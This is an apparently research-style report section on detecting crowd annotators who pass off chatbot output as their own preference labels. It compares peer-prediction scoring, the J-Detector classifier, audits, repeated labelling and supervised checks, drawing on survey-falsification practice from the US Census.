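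### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a family of methods for rewarding honest answers when nobody can check them. Nolan Miller and two colleagues introduced it in 2005. In their version, a person's payment depends on how well their answer predicts the answer of a randomly chosen peer. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that honesty is only one of the stable outcomes, and that others can pay at least as well. For example, if every annotator always clicks the first response, they all predict one another perfectly.

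Later versions stop rewarding such habits by paying nothing for unrelated answers. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) gives this as one of two conditions for a large class of methods that pay people according to how much information their answers give about other people's answers.

The correlated agreement mechanism, from 2016, meets the condition by measuring how often two people agree on the same question and subtracting how often their answers to different questions match. Suppose 5% of messages in a moderation task are toxic. Someone who marks everything "not toxic" agrees with an accurate colleague 95% of the time on the same message, but also 95% of the time on different messages, and so scores zero.

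A chatbot user still scores well under this mechanism. In the earlier example, if the more popular response is equally likely to be first or second, answers to different questions agree half the time. Two honest annotators score 0.125 against each other, a chatbot user scores 0.10 against an honest annotator, and two chatbot users score 0.50.

### Agreement beyond the chatbot's answer

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, changed the mechanism so that copying a chatbot should earn little or nothing. The vendor asks an LLM to label the pairs, or a sample of them, then groups them by the LLM's label and calculates correlated agreement within each group. The different question used in the subtraction is therefore always one that the LLM answered the same way. An annotator's score is the average over the groups, weighted by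 how common each LLM label is.

In a hypothetical group of pairs for which the LLM chose response A, honest annotators choose A 70% of the time. Two of them would agree by chance on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of pairs, but they agree on 66% because some of the LLM's choices have a flaw that several people notice. The table shows how four annotators would score against an honest peer.

| Annotator | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement on different pairs | Score |
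|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 66% | 58% | 0.08 |
| Copies the LLM and always answers A | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Copies half the time, honest otherwise | 68% | 64% | 0.04 |

The copier, which always answers A, has the highest raw agreement in the table but scores zero because its answers don't help predict which of these pairs other people will answer differently.

On a graded scale, two annotators may agree in substance without giving the same score. Zhang and colleagues let the data decide what counts as agreement. For scores $h$ and $l$ on a pair that the LLM labelled $k$, the program calculates

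$$\Delta_{h,l,k} = P(h,l \mid k) - P(h \mid k)\,P(l \mid k).$$

The first term is how often two annotators give those scores to the same pair, and the second is how often they would do so by chance. If the difference is positive, the two scores count as agreeing. "Better" and "slightly better" might then count as agreement, while "better" and "slightly worse" would not.

The method needs at least two annotators to label each pair, but no two annotators need to share many pairs, because the program can compare an annotator with a different colleague each time. This makes it more practical than percent-match tests on projects where the same two annotators seldom label the same pair. It also needs no training data.

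### The assumptions that failed

Zhang and colleagues prove that the method works against every kind of cheating, within a margin of error, if two conditions hold. Given the vendor's LLM label, a copier's label must reveal almost nothing more about the right answer, and two copiers' labels must be almost independent of each other.

They tested both assumptions by having each of five LLMs label the same questions in three separate runs. One run stood in for the vendor's labels and the other two for the copiers' labels. Both assumptions generally failed, even when all three runs came from the same model.

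Suppose instead that the copier's chatbot repeats the vendor's answer A on 90% of the pairs and switches to B on the other 10%. It probably switches on the closest pairs, where honest annotators are also less sure, so suppose that only half of them choose A there. The copier now agrees with an honest peer on 70% of pairs, compared with 66% by chance, and scores 0.04, which is half of an honest annotator's score, without having read anything.

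A weaker assumption is enough if cheating is simple, meaning that on each pair the annotator either judges honestly or submits an answer that doesn't depend on their own judgment. After accounting for the vendor's labels, honest annotators' labels then only need to be more strongly connected with each other than copiers' labels are with those of honest annotators or other copiers. This held in almost every test in which the vendor used the same model as the copier. When the vendor used a different model, copiers' labels often kept much more of their connection with honest annotators' labels after this adjustment.

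The one exception was GPT-4 on preference labels. Zhang and colleagues measured connections by adding up the absolute values of $\Delta$, which would give 0.16 for the honest annotators in the example. Two runs of GPT-4 scored 0.256 after accounting for a third run, while two people scored 0.225. If enough annotators used GPT-4, they could therefore outscore honest colleagues by matching one another. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used peer prediction to evaluate LLMs and also found that it can fail when most participants are deceptive.

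The weaker assumption doesn't cover an annotator who reads both responses, asks a chatbot and combines its opinion with their own. Zhang and colleagues prove that some ways of combining the two can score higher than honest work. They consider such strategies complex and impractical, and their example is rather contrived. But people who produce LLM-assisted labels routinely combine opinions without any strategy, so the proof doesn't guarantee anything about those labels.

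### Planted cheaters

Zhang and colleagues tested how well the method detects cheaters by replacing randomly chosen annotators in real datasets with simulated cheaters. The preference dataset had 10,461 comparisons on a scale from 0 to 4. Two ordinary annotators and two experts had labelled each comparison, and each person had labelled about 180. In the simulations, up to 20% of annotators submitted an LLM's label for every item, up to 20% drew labels at random in the dataset's usual proportions, and up to 20% gave the most common label 90% of the time. The researchers treated the remaining annotators as honest.

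For each LLM the chatbot users copied, the table gives the average AUC for separating all three kinds of cheater from the original annotators.

| LLM that cheaters copied | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Dawid-Skene | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
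| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

A fifth method, which counted an agreement only when the agreed label differed from the vendor's LLM label, reached 0.70 with GPT-4. When cheaters used GPT-4, every alternative did worse than chance in at least one in ten trials, while the new method stayed above 0.77 in nine out of ten.

The Dawid-Skene model did as well or better with the four weaker LLMs, probably because their labels differed enough from people's to stand out as errors. GPT-4's labels apparently did not, and the Dawid-Skene model began to score them favorably as the share of cheaters grew. The first row is the most relevant because annotators today would use a much stronger model than GPT-4.

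With GPT-4 cheaters, the new method did only slightly better than ordinary correlated agreement on labels for hateful comments (0.85 versus 0.84), offensive comments (0.94 versus 0.92) and toxic comments (0.91 versus 0.89).

The experiment was easier than real detection in two ways. The simulated chatbot users copied every label, and the vendor's labels came from the same model as theirs. In a separate test, cheaters chose at random between two LLMs, and the vendor scored everyone once for each LLM and kept the lower score. The method remained the most robust, but the vendor knew which two LLMs to use.

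Treating the original annotators as honest may have made the measured AUC somewhat too low. They came from Prolific, and some of them may have cheated too. Any low scores the method correctly gave those people counted as mistakes.

An AUC of 0.85 is too low to justify dismissing anyone. If the scores of honest annotators and cheaters follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of honest annotators would catch about 43% of cheaters. Among 1,000 annotators, of whom 5% cheat, it would flag about 21 cheaters and 48 honest people.

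The method also needs many labels from each person. In the example with a score of 0.08, suppose the program compares each label with one colleague's label on the same pair and one on a different pair. The AUC for separating honest annotators from complete copiers is about 0.87 with 180 labels per person, but about 0.66 with 25, which is close to the average in NVIDIA's published data. Comparing each label with several colleagues' labels would help, but a vendor would have to pay for the extra labels.

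The vendor can save money by collecting its own LLM labels for only some of the questions. In most of the tests, labelling half of them was enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement, and sometimes a fifth was enough.

Honest people with unusual tastes will also score low, because the method only credits preferences that colleagues share. Removing people with unusual response patterns can change a dataset considerably. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed annotators whose answers were highly inconsistent, which flipped the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many such answers aren't genuine preferences, but people can be inconsistent or eccentric without using a chatbot.

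### J-Detector

Peer prediction doesn't use the content of the two responses. But LLM judges have known biases, such as a preference for long or complex answers, and a detector could check for those biases in an annotator's choices.

Suppose that people choose the longer of two equally good responses 55% of the time and a chatbot chooses it 70% of the time. An annotator who uses the chatbot is then about 3.6 times as likely as one who doesn't to choose the longer response in 12 out of 16 such pairs. If 5% of annotators use the chatbot, an annotator with this result still has only a 16% chance of being one of them, so a useful detector has to combine many such clues.

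J-Detector, which Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, introduced, does this in three steps:

1. It describes the responses. Software measures features such as length, variety of vocabulary, readability, sentence complexity and hedging. A small LLM also rates the responses, for instance on style or helpfulness. For a pair, the detector uses the differences between the two responses.
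2. A standard machine-learning model, such as a random forest, studies these features together with scores from people and from LLMs. It learns which combinations suggest a machine.
3. The detector adds up its results over a group of judgments from the same source, because one judgment contains very little evidence.

Li and colleagues tested J-Detector on JD-Bench, a benchmark they built by combining human judgments from four existing datasets, including NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 preference data, with new judgments by 20 LLMs. They compared it with two small language models trained for the same task, with and without access to the rated text. The table gives AUCs for groups of four judgments. For J-Detector, it shows the best of three versions.

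| Dataset | What each judgment contains | Baselines | J-Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Five scores for one response | 0.996–0.997 | 1.000 |
| NeurIPS peer reviews | Five scores for one paper | 0.993–0.995 | 0.999 |
| ANTIQUE | Relevance of several documents | 0.488–0.568 | 0.933 |
| HelpSteer3 | One preference between two responses | 0.634–0.657 | 0.770 |

When judgments contain five scores, detection is nearly perfect even without the text, apparently because people and LLMs combine the scores differently. A single preference has no such combination to examine. Text features noticeably improve detection in that case, though 0.77 is still weak. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes J-Detector as reliable across several datasets, which overstates its performance on preference labels. Li and colleagues also asked an LLM to identify the machine judgments directly,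 and it did no better than chance.

The near-perfect figures may partly reflect how Li and colleagues collected the machine judgments. Their prompt for HelpSteer2 asked for scores from 0 to 4 on five aspects but didn't explain what each number meant. An annotator who pasted the project's full guidelines into a chatbot would probably get scores closer to a trained person's. The HelpSteer3 prompt let LLMs answer 0 for "about the same", although NVIDIA's annotators had no zero on their scale. A detector could therefore learn to treat zeros as a sign of a machine, at least where averaging several people's scores hadn't also produced zeros.

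### More labels, more aspects and finer scales

Li and colleagues report most of their other results as F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of machine-written groups that the detector flags. Random guessing scored about 50%.

On NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, F1 rose from 63.9% for single judgments to 85.0% for groups of 16. This is encouraging for a vendor because the average annotator in that dataset gave more than 16 labels. Using only one of the five scores in each peer review cut F1 from 97.2% to 72.3%. Merging HelpSteer3's seven levels into three, so that "much better" and "slightly better" became the same answer, cut it from 72.9% to 57.7%.

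Li and colleagues summarize these effects in a formula:

$$D = 1 - \exp\left(-\beta\, m\, d\, \log S\; \delta^2\right)$$

$D$ runs from 0 (undetectable) to 1. Here $m$ is the number of judgments in the group, $d$ is the number of aspects, $S$ is the number of levels on the scale, $\delta$ is the gap between how people and the LLM distribute their answers, and $\beta$ is a constant that depends on the dataset and model. Under the formula, a label on a seven-level scale counts as much as $\log 7/\log 2 \approx 2.8$ labels that only name the better response, and scoring five aspects counts five times as much as scoring one. The second figure is optimistic because scores for helpfulness and correctness largely repeat each other.

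A vendor can make machine-written labels easier to detect by asking annotators for more detail, such as the five ratings per response in the wider HelpSteer3 project. However, more annotators may then use a chatbot to avoid the extra work.

If a project requires written comments, a vendor can combine evidence from the comments and the labels. Li and colleagues tried this on peer reviews after removing the text from 15% of them. A text detector alone scored 90.5% and J-Detector alone scored 86.2%, but together they scored 99.3%. With only 60 training examples, the combined score was 74.6%. Combining the two would probably help less for a preference label with a 20-word comment, because peer reviews are long and have five scores.

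### Using a chatbot for some of the pairs

In all of these experiments, the cheaters used an LLM for every label. Real annotators may use one only occasionally, which makes them much harder to detect. If an annotator uses a chatbot for a quarter of the pairs, the average difference between their labels and honest ones is a quarter as large, while the random variation stays about the same. A vendor then needs about 16 times as many labels to detect the difference equally well, for example 256 instead of 16.

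Every judgment in one of J-Detector's groups came from the same source, which makes the problem worse because a vendor doesn't know which of an annotator's labels to group together. The vendor could group them by day or by session, in case the annotator uses a chatbot mainly when tired, but testing more groups produces more false flags.

Annotators who use a chatbot only on difficult pairs are even harder to catch with peer prediction. Honest annotators may agree on those pairs barely more often than chance, so not knowing what they think hardly lowers a copier's score. Wrong labels on close pairs also did the most damage in Wu's experiments, so the labels a buyer most needs to find may also be the hardest to detect.

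### Mixed, unfamiliar and stronger models

A vendor's annotators won't all use the same chatbot. When Li and colleagues mixed judgments from up to ten LLMs, J-Detector's F1 on HelpSteer2 fell from 99.8% to 66.9%. The same LLMs supplied the training and test judgments, so the experiment doesn't show how the detector would handle a chatbot released after its training. Peer prediction needs no training, but the vendor still has to guess which LLMs to collect labels from.

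Zhang and colleagues consider cheating less of a problem for vendors when annotators use a variety of chatbots. If every cheater used a different LLM, their labels would have less in common, and the Dawid-Skene model could identify them as unreliable. This was reasonable for the five models they tested, but newer models from different companies have more in common. *LLMAdBench* (2026) measured preferences between responses that contained advertising. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K3 agreed with one another more than they did with three other recent models. The Dawid-Skene model might therefore rate annotators who used any of those five as reliable, as it would a group of careful people. But the vendor might need labels from only one of the five to account for much of what the others would choose.

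Models whose judgments resemble people's are also harder to detect. Among the 20 LLMs in JD-Bench, those that human voters ranked higher on the chatbot comparison site LMArena were harder to detect. Larger models were harder to detect than smaller ones from the same family, and models designed for reasoning or judging were harder to detect than ordinary ones. In the formula, detectability depends on the square of the gap $\delta$, so if the gap halves, a vendor needs four times as many labels.

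The most recent models in JD-Bench, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025. The strongest model in Zhang and colleagues' tests was GPT-4, so neither set of results covers the chatbots annotators can use now. Newer studies of LLM judges give some idea of what to expect, though they didn't test detection.

On some tasks, LLM judges already agree with people about as much as people agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used LLM judges to score scientific work in three ways and compared them with five experts. On all three, agreement between the judge and the experts was within the range of agreement between pairs of experts. For one score, the judge's kappa was 0.77, and the experts' ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls LLMs "super-consistent" if they agree with the human consensus more than people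 usually agree with each other. A vendor looking for outliers would not flag an annotator who copied such a model.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an LLM can pass as a member of a group of annotators by replacing each human in turn with the LLM and measuring whether the group's overall agreement changed. On a dataset of film ratings, the change was small enough to count as equivalent ($p = 0.004$). On a dataset of political fact-checks, the test did not establish equivalence ($p = 0.155$), but this doesn't prove that anyone could detect the LLM. Passing the test doesn't make an LLM's labels undetectable either, because the LLM can leave overall agreement unchanged while disagreeing with people on different items from those they disagree on among themselves.

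No test of the labels alone could tell an LLM from an honest annotator if the LLM's choices had the same relationship to the responses and to other people's labels as the annotator's do. *LLMAdBench* suggests that the strongest models of early 2026 didn't yet match people this closely, at least for advertising. In that study, Qwen3-8B, a small model trained on human preferences, predicted people's choices better than a majority vote of eight much larger LLMs without that training. People therefore shared some preferences that the larger LLMs' combined vote missed, and this is the kind of agreement that Zhang and colleagues' method rewards.

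A vendor can check whether this is true of its own task before relying on the method. It could have two people label the same 500 pairs under supervision, without a chatbot, and collect labels for those pairs from current LLMs. If the two people agree eight percentage points more often than the LLM labels would predict, as in the example, the difference would be more than three standard errors above zero. If they agree no more often than predicted, the method can't distinguish honest annotators from copiers on that task, because both would score the same.

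## Re-contact, repeated labelling and known-answer checks

If an LLM's labels look just like a person's, a vendor needs evidence from outside the labels to tell them apart. Survey organizations can re-contact respondents to get this evidence. A preference label has no respondent to re-contact, so vendors have to use substitutes such as repeated labelling and known-answer checks, most of which test whether a label is stable or correct rather than who made it.

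### Going back to the respondent

A re-contact is a short conversation in which, according to DeMatteis and colleagues, the caller checks that the interviewer went to the right address, conducted the interview, asked every question and followed procedures such as using the laptop. Organizations usually telephone first because visits cost more, then visit the people they couldn't reach. In US Census Bureau surveys between 1982 and 1987, repeat interviews confirmed 83% of suspected falsifications.

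When re-contacted, people can wrongly confirm or deny that they were interviewed. In a 1969 study that DeMatteis and colleagues cite, 14 of 100 people whom nobody had interviewed said that someone had. At that rate, a re-contact call would miss about one invented interview in seven. Other people forget real interviews, so the Census Bureau aims to re-contact people within two weeks. But the Census Project's *Inspector General Questions Validity of 2020 Census Post-Enumeration Survey* (2025) quotes an official finding that the bureau missed the recommended time frames when it re-interviewed people for the survey that measures the census's accuracy.

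Some respondents refuse a second conversation, and a short follow-up can't expose an interviewer who asked half the questions and invented the other answers. A supervisor who took part in the cheating could also fake the check, so many organizations make the calls from a central office. Re-contact is also expensive, and the Current Population Survey repeats only about 2% of its interviews each month.

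### Random and targeted re-contact

With so few checks, the choice of which interviews to check matters a good deal. Bredl and colleagues call face-to-face re-interviewing the most reliable way to detect falsifiers, and conclude that it works better when other indicators guide that choice.

DeMatteis and colleagues describe two studies from the 1990s that compared targeted and random checks. In the first, Hood and Bushery assumed that interviewers who falsified data on an American health survey would keep their work simple. They looked for interviewers who reported many ineligible addresses, few minority households (which got a longer interview), many short interviews or many missing telephone numbers. They compared each rate with what census data predicted for the interviewer's area, and added up the differences. Checks on the 83 interviewers with the most suspicious totals found three falsifiers,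 or 3.6%, compared with 0.2% for random checks. With only three falsifiers, the true rate for targeted checks could be from about 1% to 10%.

The second study, by Krejsa, Davis and Hill, gives firmer evidence because it checked similar numbers of randomly selected and targeted cases. The random checks found one falsifier in 1,706 cases. The targeted checks, based on signs such as a high share of vacant homes or a rush of completed cases at the end of fieldwork, found ten in 1,737. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time.

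Winker, Menold and colleagues, in *A Method for ex-post Identification of Falsifications in Survey Data*, tested a way to choose which interviewers to check, using data from the Giessen students who conducted real interviews and then invented others. They treated each student's real and invented interviews as the work of two different interviewers, and used cluster analysis to divide the resulting 156 sets of interviews into two groups. The suspect group had 70 sets, of which 61 were invented. Half of all the sets were invented, so a random choice of 70 would have included about 35. If the same error rates held in a workforce where 5% of interviewers cheat, about 26% of the suspect group would be falsifiers, and re-contacting that group's respondents would find a falsifier about five times as often as random checks. The method would still miss 22% of the falsifiers.

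How the students were paid also affected the results. Among those paid by the hour, the analysis correctly identified 84% of the invented sets and 95% of the real ones. Among those paid per interview, the figures were 75% and 85%. Winker and colleagues suggest that hourly pay made honest and invented work differ more on some indicators.

Targeted checks can't entirely replace random ones, because they miss anyone whose data look normal and give a misleading estimate of how common cheating is. *Lessons Learned from the 2020 Decennial Census* (2022), by the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, describes a design that combined the two. The Census Bureau planned to repeat about 5% of eligible interviews with households that hadn't returned a form. A random sample would include at least one case from every census taker, and further samples would cover census takers whose statistics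 were unusual or whom staff suspected.

The Census Bureau didn't finish its repeat interviews, and the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *2020 Census Alert* (2020) warned that this raised concerns about the quality of more than 500,000 cases. Three days later, the Census Bureau (2020) responded that it had checked every census taker's work for unusual patterns. Those checks are useful, but a repeat interview can also expose a fabricated interview that shows no unusual pattern.

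### How many audits it takes

Suppose a worker has faked a share $f$ of a large number of items, and an auditor who examines an item always recognizes a fake. The chance that $k$ random audits all miss the fakes is $(1-f)^k$, so the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

If 10% of the items are fake, 22 audits find at least one about 90% of the time. If the auditor recognizes only a share $s$ of the fakes, $f$ in the formula becomes $fs$. The table gives the number of audits needed for a 90% chance of finding at least one fake. Its middle column uses $s$ = 86%, because 14 of 100 people in the 1969 study wrongly confirmed an interview.

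| Share of items faked | Auditor recognizes all fakes | Recognizes 86% | Recognizes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 267 | 460 |
| 5% | 45 | 53 | 91 |
| 10% | 22 | 26 | 45 |
| 50% | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Random audits easily catch someone who fakes half of their work, but they rarely catch an annotator who uses a chatbot for one pair in a hundred. Fakes are not much easier to find in a small workload. If an annotator has given 30 labels and faked three, the vendor must audit 16 of the 30 for a 90% chance of finding a fake.

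Wrong accusations are a bigger problem than missed fakes. Suppose the auditor recognizes every fake but also marks 5% of genuine items as fake. After 22 audits, 68% of honest workers will have at least one mark against them. If the vendor acted only on four or more marks, it would accuse about 2% of honest workers, but it would catch only 40% of the workers who fake a tenth of their items, instead of 90%.

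For preference labels, even 5% is optimistic. If each audit compares a label with an expert's, and honest people disagree on one pair in five, 99% of honest annotators will disagree with the expert at least once in 22 audits. So a disagreement can't count as a detected fake the way a respondent's denial that an interview took place can.

### What can stand in for the respondent

| Check | What it tests | How a chatbot user fares |
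|---|---|---|
| The same annotator relabels the pair later | Stability | Passes if the chatbot repeats its answer |
| An expert relabels the pair | Agreement with the expert | Passes if the chatbot agrees with experts as often as people do |
| Known-answer checks | Correctness on clear cases | Passes if the chatbot is accurate |
| The annotator explains a choice live | Whether the annotator can give reasons for it | May have to invent reasons on the spot |
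| A supervisor watches the annotator work | Who makes the judgments in that session | Has to do without the chatbot |

A known-answer check is a pair whose better response the vendor already knows, mixed in with ordinary pairs. The Euro 2024 example from NVIDIA's guidelines could serve as one, because the guidelines settle which response ranks higher. Suppose a vendor plants 20 such pairs and requires 16 correct answers:

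| Annotator | Correct on each check | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 95% | 99.7% |
| Copies an accurate chatbot | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Reads half and clicks at random on the rest | 72.5% | 32% |
| Clicks at random on everything | 50% | 0.6% |

Known-answer checks are very good at catching random clicking, but they can't catch an annotator who uses a good chatbot, and they cover only clear cases. A vendor could look for pairs that people judge correctly and chatbots get wrong, much as Walzenbach's survey used a trick question to expose falsifiers. The vendor would have to keep replacing these pairs as chatbots improved and annotators warned one another about them.

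Asking an annotator to explain a choice on a video call comes closer to testing who made it. If someone preferred the response that names England as the winner of Euro 2024, but sees the mistake as soon as a supervisor asks about it, they probably didn't read the pair carefully the first time. But a quick thinker can read the pair on the call and justify a label that came from a chatbot. Honest people also forget their reasons, so the supervisor should show them the pair again. Some explain themselves badly under pressure or in a second language.

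Watching someone work is the most direct check. Telephone survey centres do this routinely. DeMatteis and colleagues report that supervisors listen in on 5% to 15% of cases, and that survey organizations usually consider this enough to detect and deter falsification. A vendor could watch an annotator through a shared screen and a camera. This would show whether the annotator can do the job without a chatbot, but not whether they use one when unobserved.

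A vendor can get evidence about an annotator's unsupervised work by having them relabel some of it under supervision. It could use 50 pairs that the annotator first labelled some weeks ago. Suppose an honest annotator repeats 85% of their original choices, while someone who originally copied a chatbot matches only 65% of its choices when judging for themselves. If the vendor flags anyone with 37 matches or fewer, it will flag about 93% of the people who copied every label and 3% of the honest ones.

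That is much better than any test of labels alone, but the rates are hypothetical and the result depends on the gap between them. If the annotator's own judgment matches the chatbot's on 80% of pairs, the test flags only 19% of copiers. It does no better against someone who used the chatbot for a quarter of the pairs, because they would also match about 80% of their earlier labels. People may also judge more carefully when a supervisor watches, which would make some honest but hurried annotators look like copiers.

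Supervised relabelling takes too long to use on everyone. At two minutes a pair, 1,000 annotators would need about 1,670 hours. The 93 people flagged in the example near the start (45 fabricators and 48 honest annotators) would need 155 hours. If all the fabricators had copied a chatbot throughout, the session would flag about 42 of them and only one or two honest people.

### Monitoring and pay in *How Humans Help LLMs*

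Liu and colleagues work out how many checks a company needs to tell careful annotators from careless ones. In their model, described earlier, an annotator labels a share $\eta$ of the pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The company wants to know whether $\eta$ is close to a target, such as 95%, or below a limit, such as 80%.

Liu and colleagues first consider an expert who inspects some of the labels. They calculate the lowest error rate any such inspection could achieve, even if the expert knew exactly what share of people would prefer each response. On three of four public datasets, the expert has to inspect 100 to 500 labels to bring the errors down to a reasonable level, because people's preferences on most pairs are close to evenly split. On the fourth, Skywork, the better response is usually clear and far fewer labels are enough. If an annotator gives 1,000 labels a week,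 the company would have to inspect a few hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that it could then pay the experts to do the labelling instead, although it would still have to check the experts.

Their alternative is to slip some pairs into the queue twice and count how often the annotator gives the same answer. If a careful person changes their answer with probability $\delta/2$, the chance of a match is

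$$\frac{1+(1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}.$$

The same formula applies to an expert's label, with $1-\delta$ replaced by a measure of how strongly the annotator and expert lean the same way. Suppose that on every pair, 80% of careful people, experts included, prefer the same response. A fully careful annotator then agrees with the expert 68% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs agrees 64.4% of the time. The company needs about 1,900 expert labels to tell these two annotators apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction. If careful people change their own answers only 5% of the time, the same two annotators match their earlier answers on 95% and 86% of repeated pairs, and about 110 repeats are enough.

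Repeated pairs are clearly better for finding people who click at random. But the model assumes that careless labels are coin flips, so it doesn't cover machine-written ones. If a chatbot gives the same answer 95% of the time, an annotator who copies it will match 95% of their earlier labels, the same rate as a fully careful person. An annotator who always picks the first response will match every time, unless the vendor changes the order of the responses.

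Liu and colleagues then ask how a company should pay annotators when it can see only the results of these checks. The annotator decides how much effort to make after seeing the pay scheme. They compare a bonus scheme, where the annotator gets a base salary plus a fixed bonus if enough repeated labels match, with a linear scheme, where pay rises steadily with the share that match.

They measure each scheme by how far the company falls short of the result it would get if it could see effort directly. With $n$ checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ for the bonus and $1/n$ for linear pay, and they prove that no scheme can improve on the $1/n$ rate. If the company quadruples its checks, the shortfall falls to about a quarter under linear pay, but only to a little under half under the bonus. The bonus improves more slowly because a careful annotator may still narrowly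 miss the pass mark through bad luck and lose the whole bonus, and people who dislike that risk want higher pay to accept it. If annotators didn't mind risk, linear pay would have no shortfall with any number of checks.

Earlier research found that bonuses work best when a worker can choose among only a few levels of effort. Liu and colleagues assume annotators can choose any level, which seems more realistic for a long queue of pairs. They support the pay schemes with mathematical analysis and simulations based partly on real preference data, so their evidence doesn't show how actual annotators would respond.

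Either scheme could also encourage chatbot use, because it pays people for giving the same answer twice and a chatbot lets them do that with almost no effort. If a vendor introduced such a bonus without supervised checks, consistency might rise because more annotators had stopped judging the pairs themselves.

### Inconsistency and unsettled opinions

Repeated pairs also raise doubts about honest annotators, because people don't always have a stable preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues studied this in two datasets of scores from 0 to 100. In PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words. Annotators' two scores for these pairs differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls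 and 0 to an equivalent request.

In the other dataset, PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. Judging from the content, they classed 25 of these as "non-attitudes", answers from people with no real opinion. For example, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. In one of these, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive. Four cases looked like confusion or careless reading, and one like a real but unsettled view. These categories depend on the researchers' reading of the content, and a random click on "Hello" would look the same as a non-attitude.

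Removing inconsistent annotators can change the results considerably. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. As mentioned earlier, removing the highly inconsistent annotators from this dataset flipped 18.6% of the majority's harm verdicts. Removing the same number of people at random would probably have flipped some close verdicts too, so inconsistency may not explain the whole figure. PluriHarms leaves open whether this kind of filtering produces better reward models.

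Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer clear items consistently, and that they depend on the wording and type of content. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation between annotators. These results are fairly good evidence that carelessness isn't the only cause, but attention checks wouldn't rule out occasional chatbot use.

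How consistently someone answers is therefore poor evidence, by itself, of whether they fabricated their labels. A vendor can learn more by repeating both clear and close pairs. Someone who clicks at random will be inconsistent on both, while an honest person with unsettled opinions should be consistent on the clear ones. Someone who uses a chatbot to choose labels may be consistent on both, so unusually steady answers on close pairs could be a reason for a supervised check.

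Unsettled opinions also weaken the case for Liu and colleagues' method. If careful people change their answers on 20% of repeated pairs instead of 5%, the number of repeats needed in the earlier example rises from about 110 to about 530. A company that still assumed 5% would conclude that a fully careful annotator had been careful only two thirds of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues measured scores, and choices between two responses may be more stable, so a vendor should measure the rate on its own task before using it to judge annotators.

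### What a flag justifies

A statistical flag is only a reason to investigate, so DeMatteis and colleagues recommend penalties, from a reprimand to dismissal, only after the organization has determined that the person falsified data.

The plan for the 2020 census, as described by the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, applied that principle. Someone other than the original census taker repeated the interview, and a computer compared the two versions. Clerks reviewed the cases that the computer couldn't verify and recorded a "fail" if there was a problem but no sign of intent. If a case looked like deliberate falsification, a clerk's supervisor could recommend a "hard fail", but a regional office made the final decision. More than two fails led to a conversation with the worker's supervisors. After six, the regional office could stop giving the worker new cases and have all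 their remaining eligible work repeated.

The Census Bureau's *Nonresponse Followup Quality Assurance Results Report* says the bureau dismissed census takers who had falsified work or had too many poor-quality cases. But the Inspector General found that the bureau didn't dismiss them promptly, and that some kept working, moved to other census operations or received bonuses.

A vendor could use similar stages:

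- **More audits.** A single unusual statistic is enough to justify these, because they cost an honest annotator very little if the vendor pays for the extra time.
- **Withheld labels.** If several different kinds of evidence point the same way, the vendor can hold back the labels while it investigates. It can also train a reward model with and without them to see whether they matter. Permanent removal is riskier, since it may discard honest minority opinions along with the fakes.
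- **Dismissal.** This should require evidence about who made the judgments, such as an admission or a supervised session that the annotator's earlier labels clearly fail to match. A low agreement score or an inconsistent set of answers isn't enough.

Honest annotators also need a way to respond when their work is flagged. The census plan required supervisors to record a worker's explanation when software raised an alert, such as when someone completed a case far from the address. But of the 68 data-quality alerts the Inspector General examined, 65 lacked either the worker's explanation or a record of what the supervisor did. One supervisor closed a distance alert with the note "done from car". The Census Bureau said some distance alerts seemed to be errors, so a worker could have faced a penalty for a software fault.

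Vendors have a reason to keep their methods secret, and reviewers of OpenAI contractors may not tell colleagues why they suspect AI use. A supervised session partly solves this problem, because a flagged annotator can show that their judgments match their earlier labels without learning what caused the flag. The vendor should let them use any assistive software they normally rely on, and someone other than the original reviewer should make the decision. If the vendor records how many flagged people clear themselves, it will have a rough lower limit on how many honest annotators its tests flag, since some will leave without appealing.
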